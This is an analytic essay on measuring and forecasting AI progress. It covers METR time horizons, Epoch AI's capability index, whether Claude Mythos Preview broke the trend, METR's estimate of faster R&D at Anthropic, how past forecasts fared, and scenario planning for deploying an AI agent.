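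METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on expert estimates instead. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits the curve

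probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log h − log t)))

where t is the task's length in human time and h is the model's 50% time horizon. This is the ECI formula with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that the difficulty comes from human working times, whereas the ECI infers it from the scores of the models themselves.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and a model with a two-hour horizon may still fail some two-hour tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

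The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon, unless METR happened to use stronger people on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

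### Testing eight curves

Adding constants to a formula nearly always lets it fit past data better, so a curve that bends upwards through old scores is weak evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a stricter test, comparing eight curves by how well each predicted scores that were not used to fit it.

| Curve | Formula for the score at time t | What it would mean |
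|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A one-off jump, a new pace, or both |
| Line with a possible break | One straight segment or two | The pace changed at some date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
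| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The pace itself grows by a fixed percentage a year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from later scores, mainly those of the next six months. They then added one more model and repeated the process until the data ran out. They also checked that more frequent releases had not made progress look faster than it was.

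They applied the test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the reasoning split predicted best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started higher than the earlier trend implied and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

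The evidence for a break is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of the trend. On each of the three measures, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split, although these forecasts would diverge enormously over a few years. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer around the same time, so the data can't show which change caused the break.

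The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. But it also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break harder to detect.

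### Claude Mythos Preview in months of trend

Few people have any sense of how big a five-point jump on the ECI is. Dividing by the trend turns it into time:

months ahead = 12 × (score − score on the trend line) / points gained per year

If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a model 5 points above the trend line is about four months ahead. Time horizons grow by doubling, so a model's lead is the number of doublings it is above the trend multiplied by the doubling time.

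Anthropic has made this comparison on its own version of the index, the AECI. Its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, scored one point above the trend, which is less than a month ahead and within the margin of error.

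Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity, mentioned earlier, was about seven months, with an interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's five months falls within that interval, so these figures do not show that Mythos Preview was further ahead in hacking than in general ability. They also cover only exploiting flaws, and the gain in finding them was unclear.

Epoch AI reports that sceptics also objected that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. The matching scores are a fair reason to doubt that Anthropic had a long lead over its rivals. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, since it also depends on a model's safeguards and how fast defenders repair their software.

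Anthropic restricted access to the model, and the general public did not get one of the same class until Claude Fable 5 in June. A chart of generally available models would therefore have shown the jump about two months late.

Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend also depends on the baseline. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was roughly as capable as one would expect given its larger size and the time elapsed, but that the renewed ability to make models larger was effectively a trend break.

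One model's score isn't enough to tell whether a jump is a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Suppose the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, then either jumps 5 points and continues at the same pace, or doesn't jump but starts rising by 28 points a year. The score would be the same in both cases about four months after the break, but 9 points higher in the second case after a year. Analysts would need several more models to distinguish the two, and companies may have those models long before the public does.

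### A faster pace at Anthropic

METR was able to include such models in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

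The interval covers statistical noise but not the analysts' choices. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the company's later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

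The argument that Mythos was a single jump, with the same pace of progress before and after it, fails once unreleased models are included on the chart. Someone looking only at public models could still make that argument, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It remains possible that there was both a jump and a faster pace afterward. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well.

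The same user estimated METR's new, faster trend at 29 points a year, so a 5-point lead equals about two months of progress instead of four. A lead given in months therefore means little unless the analyst states which trend was used to calculate it.

METR's conclusions about the cause are harder to assess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore check the benchmark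 trend to some extent, but have to take the rest largely on trust. METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimates how much faster AI would have to make researchers to double the overall pace of capability progress. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows a range of two to three times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

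Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour × compute. Raising that rate two- to threefold without more compute then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

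The agreement is striking, but informal reports are weak evidence and the square root is an assumption. If the rate of discovery depended on labour to the power of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same reasoning would give three to five times the labour, before allowing for harder discoveries.

### How rare large jumps are

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is based on the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to inputs such as compute and research effort. The history of technology offers a reason to expect this. AI Impacts, a research group, had earlier searched that history for sudden leaps and found only ten clear cases in which a measure advanced at once by more than a century's worth of its earlier progress, as explosive power did with the first nuclear weapons. Each trend it studied had about one such leap per thousand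 years, even though the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain them.

None of the events in this section comes close to that standard. Even ten years of progress at 14 ECI points a year would be a jump of 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Mythos Preview was ahead by five to seven months. These events are consistent with the base rate, but the base rate is little help to planners because it covers jumps far larger than the ones they have to prepare for.

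Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes those in fast-moving fields look small. Explosives had improved slowly for centuries, so the first nuclear weapons equalled an enormous number of years of earlier progress. AI improves so quickly that a model can gain a dangerous ability while being only months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's data on reasoning models and the Mythos case suggest that jumps of this size are not rare, although two cases in about three years are too few for a reliable rate.

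METR's finding is also consistent with Google DeepMind's assumption. If AI systems do more of the research, research effort grows faster, so progress in capabilities can speed up in calendar time while remaining smooth relative to effort. A planner who relies on the assumption would still have to track how much of the research AI is doing.

### Whether the scales have equal units

All these comparisons of pace assume that ten points at the top of a scale represent as much progress as ten points further down. Gregory Lewis's essay *General capability* (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has such equal units. A model with a higher score is probably better, but nobody can say how much better.

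For the ECI, Lewis traces the problem to the logistic curve. A rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% as three, but only because Epoch AI chose that curve. Other curves would fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis compares this with IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 by convention rather than by measurement.

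Time horizons have real units, but treating them as amounts of capability leads to odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids this, but it also turns the exponential curve into a fairly straight line.

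Lewis offers another explanation for the 2024 acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. Their slopes were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks, so they turned small differences between models into large differences in score. METR's collection similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones that seem to separate models more sharply. Steady progress could therefore have appeared to speed up on both measures at about the same time, but not on WeirdML, which is a single benchmark. Lewis considers the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

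The explanation weakens the case that three measures independently confirmed a break, since they may share the same flaw. Analysts could test the explanation by recalculating the trend with a fixed set of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* takes a step toward this by scoring models on benchmarks from one field at a time, which shows how much a model's score depends on which benchmarks are used.

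Converting leads into months answers part of Lewis's objection. If someone stretched the upper half of the ECI to twice its length, a model's lead in points would change, but the number of months before other models caught up would not, because that depends only on the order of the models. Lewis accepts that the order is fairly reliable. A lead over a trend line, such as the estimates for Mythos Preview, is less secure, because the analyst has to assume that the line would have stayed straight. Claims about pace are the most vulnerable to the objection, because stretching the scale would raise METR's figure of 1.9 without any change in the models.

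For practical questions, Lewis recommends looking at evidence about the specific concern. Someone worried about cyberattacks could track incidents, insurance premiums and specialised tests instead of asking whether AI in general is accelerating. This seems sensible for cybersecurity, but it helps less with an ability nobody has identified yet, because a general index may be the only early sign of it.

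### Shorter horizons in company data

A real trend on benchmarks can also be misleading about ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have released time-horizon estimates for models that their own staff use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares these with horizons estimated from ECI scores and METR's data. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figures for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

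The gap is wider for the strongest models of the time. Naam's benchmark-based estimate for 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

METR had already warned of a gap in this direction. Unlike most jobs, its tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and require little background knowledge. It expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It has also found that models do much worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

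Naam's critics add that some of the tasks in the company data may be impossible. If a quarter of the requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on only 75%, so a method that requires 80% success would give a very short horizon or none at all. The critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies. Naam replies at length, but no one can settle whether Anthropic is far ahead without comparable data from the company, which Naam criticises it for not publishing.

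If the gap were constant, workplace results would trail benchmarks by a fixed delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months, so planners could use the benchmark trend to anticipate what will happen in workplaces. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. This evidence covers only five months at one company, but if the pattern continues, planners could infer little from a jump on benchmarks about when, or whether, a similar jump will reach ordinary work.

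### When the tests run out

Jumps in capability are hardest to measure in the strongest models, because those models complete nearly every task in the collection used to test them. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but by May it was warning that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

The problem was already visible in the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so this looks like about eight months of progress. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no improvement to about two years of progress.

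The logistic formula shows why gaps in ability are harder to measure as models become more capable. On tasks of equal difficulty with a slope of 1, a model whose ability is four units above the difficulty fails 1.8% of the time, and a model six units above fails 0.25% of the time. On 228 tasks, the first model would fail about four and the second one or none. A few broken tasks could hide that difference, even though two units is a large gap in ability.

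METR responded with new tests in its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, which suggests that the earlier trend did not depend on the old set of tasks. But the models did worse at tasks that required judgement. They designed evaluations that METR's staff did not consider useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

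Longer tasks let a benchmark measure higher levels of capability, but measuring how long people take to do them is slow and expensive. Models are less likely to reach the maximum score on open-ended tasks, but those scores depend on human graders, who may disagree or change their standards over time. Small breaks in the trend, which analysts would most like to notice early, are therefore harder to distinguish from changes in grading.

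## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Many AI forecasts that specified a date can now be checked. Forecasters have done best at predicting benchmark scores about a year ahead, and much worse at predicting when AI would reach a particular milestone. They have overestimated some of AI's practical effects and underestimated others.

### Benchmark scores

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people it reached through X and its newsletter to predict where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the predictions of 421 respondents with what happened.

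| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
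| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, largely because of when the survey took place. While it was open, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who had answered before the news. Later respondents gave much higher figures. The group therefore failed to predict the jump, though it forecast the following year's progress well.

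Forecasts made further ahead did worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI questions that have since resolved. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% probability, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

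The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed only 0.01 million. General scepticism about technology therefore does not explain the low AI forecasts. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities.

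### Todd's scoring of four groups

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what several groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. He calls this a small error, which seems generous when a forecast can be off by a factor of three, but planners can correct for it.

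Much of the evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 with more than 330 experts and about 60 superforecasters. Todd joined in August of that year and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July of that year.

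AI nearly reached another of the panel's year-end forecasts within three weeks of the survey opening. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

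Todd mainly blames uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Many forecasters, including Todd, therefore predicted a pace between the old one and the new one. However, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by now.

### Forecasts by people who expected rapid progress

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this a little because progress might have sped up. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66. Cotra then called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true time horizon would pass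 100 hours by December.

That judgement depends on the faster pace continuing. At the old rate of slightly less than two doublings a year, 12 hours in February would become about 35 by December, still within Cotra's original range. But Cotra also relied on the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR soon warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, so the original tasks cannot reliably test a forecast of either 24 or 100 hours.

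*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described a path to superintelligence within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, checked its numbers in February 2026 and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). By July, further data had raised this to about 75%.

The average combines predictions that fared very differently. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had assumed.

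In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reversed that last judgement in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They interpreted METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from their own model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

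All of them now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. The revision is an untested forecast that relies heavily on one report, and Anthropic redacted that report's most informative evidence. But it does show that the group had learned little from a year of tracking benchmarks and revenue about the quantity it cared about most.

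### Famous problems in mathematics

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous questions, the Millennium Prize problems. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one of them. Several groups had forecast when AI would solve another, or a problem of similar standing.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 27 years away |
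| AI researchers | December 2024 | About 2054 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | January 2025 | Within about a year and a half |
| LEAP experts | August to September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

The first row comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which surveyed 2,778 researchers. Its figure is taken from VentureBeat's article on the survey, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The second row comes from Todd, and the other two come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

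On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

If the researchers assumed a constant chance each year, their median of 2054 implies a probability of only about 4% by September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and now calls this estimate "woefully off".

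The LEAP figures are harder to judge because of how the question defined success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a solution counts only once the Clay Institute accepts it, at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A proof published in September 2026 can't count before September 2028, so his 2% will probably score very well, even though it would have badly misled anyone who read it as a forecast of what AI could do by 2027.

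The figures for 2030 are a better test, and the experts disagreed widely on them. A quarter gave a probability of at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The doubters argued that talented students solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon, while a prize problem can take a whole career. They added that only one of the seven prize problems had been solved in 25 years. The optimists cited rapid progress on benchmarks and noted that proofs can be checked. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and original discoveries. Even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would not have shown how large that gap was.

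Hassabis came closest on timing. Press reports had linked his remark to Navier–Stokes, but a rival company published the first solution. Mayland said the 2030 forecast depended most on how seriously to take Hassabis. This was a sensible concern, since few people outside the companies had better information.

Even OpenAI may have had little warning. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it started its attempt after hearing rumours on 1 September that two prize problems had been solved, and after noticing a "step change" in an internal model. Its agents had the solution on 5 September. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already spent almost a year on the problem with AI tools and made a breakthrough on 15 August. Who deserves credit is disputed. Outsiders could see that AI was getting better at mathematics,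 but the information that would have helped them predict the date more precisely was private.

### Biological risk

Experts have both underestimated and overestimated AI's abilities in biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

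In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 already matched them when the researchers ran the test. By the specialists' own reasoning, a risk they had expected to be years away was already present. They thought safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders would together bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

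The nonprofit Active Site later tested how much AI helped people in a laboratory. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and the others also had AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three tasks, compared with 12% of those without it. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

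Virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, gave a median of 40% for the AI group, and superforecasters gave 16%. These groups were small, so the ranking is tentative. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. Even so, the two studies suggest that a model can reach expert level on a test years earlier than expected while giving novices much less practical help than expected.

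### Whether errors run one way

Most of the forecasting misses on benchmarks since 2022 have been underestimates, but counting each one separately overstates the evidence because many share a single cause, the faster trend after 2024. A forecaster who didn't expect that trend would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons, and those three errors would be largely the same mistake.

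Scoring forecasts before their end date also reveals underestimates sooner than overestimates. If a panel forecasts a score for the end of 2026, an observer in October can already count it as too low if AI has passed it, but can't count it as too high until January. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be an overestimate of this kind. Question writers also tend to pick benchmarks where they expect scores to move, and a score that starts at 2% has little room to fall.

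Choosing different questions can reverse the result. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, collects the "loudest" public predictions. Four of the first five to come due were too optimistic, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions attract more attention, so this sample leans toward excessive optimism. An older set of questions showed no clear lean in either direction. In 2016, researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

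Panels of experts and superforecasters have probably underestimated how fast AI's measured abilities would improve in recent years, since the pattern appears in both the 2022 tournament and LEAP, whose organisers wrote the questions before they knew the answers. But moving every forecast earlier would have made the lab-novice and SWE-bench Verified forecasts worse. It would be more sensible for planners to leave extra room for benchmark scores to rise faster than forecast, and room for practical effects to come either faster or slower.

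Forecasters still disagree widely about the longer term. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, their median date for it was 2050. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as affordable AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

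Epoch AI notes that people like Erdil can expect a long wait even if progress on benchmarks is fast, because they doubt that benchmarks track the abilities that matter for automating work. Further surprises on benchmarks would therefore do little to settle the disagreement. A good short-range record also does not show whom to trust about larger dangers. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy so far and the probability they gave to a catastrophe by 2100.

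## Building scenarios and simulating trajectories

Forecasters disagree about how AI will develop over the next few years, and their forecasts for the last few years were often wrong, so a plan that relies on a single forecast is fragile. Scenario planning and simulation let planners consider a wider range of futures.

Scenario planning works best when people can't agree on the odds, or when the outcome depends on choices nobody can model mathematically, such as how governments would respond to a sudden gain in AI hacking ability. Simulation works best for something analysts already measure, such as a benchmark score, when they have some idea of what makes it change.

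### From dimensions to scenarios

Scenario planning has six steps:

1. Choose the dimensions, which are the uncertain features of the future that matter most to the decision.
2. Give each dimension a few possible values, such as "slow" and "fast".
3. Remove inconsistent combinations.
4. Write out a few of the remaining combinations as stories.
5. Test each plan in every story.
6. Name early signs that would show which story is unfolding.

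The number of combinations grows quickly as dimensions are added. Two dimensions with two values each give four combinations, but ten dimensions with five values each give 5^10, or 9,765,625. Someone who spent a minute on each would need more than 18 years of nonstop work. The research group Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through every combination for at most about four to six dimensions. It cites a study by Kilian and colleagues that had 14 dimensions and 15,116,544 combinations.

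Using fewer values per dimension greatly reduces the number of combinations. Ten yes-or-no dimensions give only 1,024. Planners can also check pairs of values instead of whole combinations. Ten dimensions with five values each have 1,125 such pairs, and ruling out one pair removes 390,625 combinations.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used both methods. It began with 25 dimensions and kept nine that were as independent as possible. Treating these as yes-or-no questions gave 512 combinations. Its staff then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent. For example, they ruled out one developer being at least a year ahead of all others while the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival, unless countries had signed a binding AI safety agreement. The four exclusions they describe would leave 210 combinations. They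 grouped the remaining combinations into ten storylines, which they revised with feedback from 20 outside experts.

Some of these exclusions are debatable. The staff ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China unless AI could greatly speed up AI research, but governments might also race for an AI that was good only at hacking. They also dropped some futures they considered plausible, because others seemed more useful to policymakers. The share of scenarios in which something happens therefore doesn't show how likely it is.

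Kilian and colleagues instead surveyed experts and used a computer to group their forecasts into four clusters. This is quick, but the scenarios repeat the experts' errors. Hua and Belfield had 486 combinations, so they examined most dimensions separately. As Convergence Analysis points out, that can miss important interactions. For example, fast progress might be welcome if making AI safe is easy and disastrous if it is hard.

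### Testing a decision in a small grid

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer customers and gives it access to their accounts. The company wants to switch to each new model the day it comes out, and its staff review the agent's work every three months. Progress may be slow or fast, and the gains may be narrow or broad, which gives four scenarios.

| | Narrow gains, such as in hacking alone | Broad gains |
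|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | The plan works. Each model is only slightly stronger, so reviews find most problems while they are small. | The plan mostly works if staff add tests as the agent becomes able to do more. |
| Sudden progress | The plan fails. The agent could be able to break into other systems for up to three months before a review. | The plan fails badly. The agent may have several dangerous abilities that the review does not test. |

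The plan fails whenever progress is sudden, so the speed of progress matters more to this decision than its breadth. Breadth still affects the remedy. The company could handle a sudden gain in hacking by testing each model for that ability before the switch, but sudden broad gains require protection that works without knowing which abilities will improve, such as limits on what the agent can access and a quick way to return to the old model.

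The next table compares three plans by the company's yearly gain or loss in millions of dollars, using invented figures. A plan's regret in a cell is the amount by which its result falls short of the best plan's result in that cell.

| Plan | Gradual, narrow | Gradual, broad | Sudden, narrow | Sudden, broad | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on release day | 10 | 14 | −20 | −40 | 43 |
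| Test first and limit access | 8 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Keep the old model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

Testing first gives the best result in only one cell, but it is never more than $3 million behind the best plan. Analysts use robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, to find plans like this, which do tolerably well in most futures. In a full analysis, they simulate each plan in thousands of futures, look for what the failures have in common, then revise the plan and run it again. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, which the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes as a situation where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown.

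The table also implies that, if narrow and broad gains are equally likely, switching on release day has a higher average return than testing first only when the chance of sudden progress is below about 7%. So the company only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure. Scenario planning can thus help identify the right questions to forecast, as Convergence Analysis argues.

The grid leaves out whether attackers also have the new model. If they do, keeping the old one could be much riskier than it appears in the grid. Adding this dimension would double the number of cells to eight.

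The company could look for early signs by tracking how far new models are above the trend and whether their gains extend across several fields. But a sudden gain may come without any sign in earlier releases. The company should therefore limit the agent's access from the start and use the signs to decide when to relax or tighten the limits.

### Published scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a single detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is a set of shorter scenarios written for the OECD. The table compares both with the scenario sets from the Centre for Future Generations and the British government.

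| Exercise | Dimensions | Result | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | None; the authors wrote the story one period at a time | One story with two endings | None for the whole story, although the authors aimed for accuracy |
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no questions | Five scenarios, with alternative endings | Considered but not assigned |
| OECD | Mainly the pace of progress | Four scenarios and eight variants | None |
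| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5 | Five scenarios | None |

#### One detailed story

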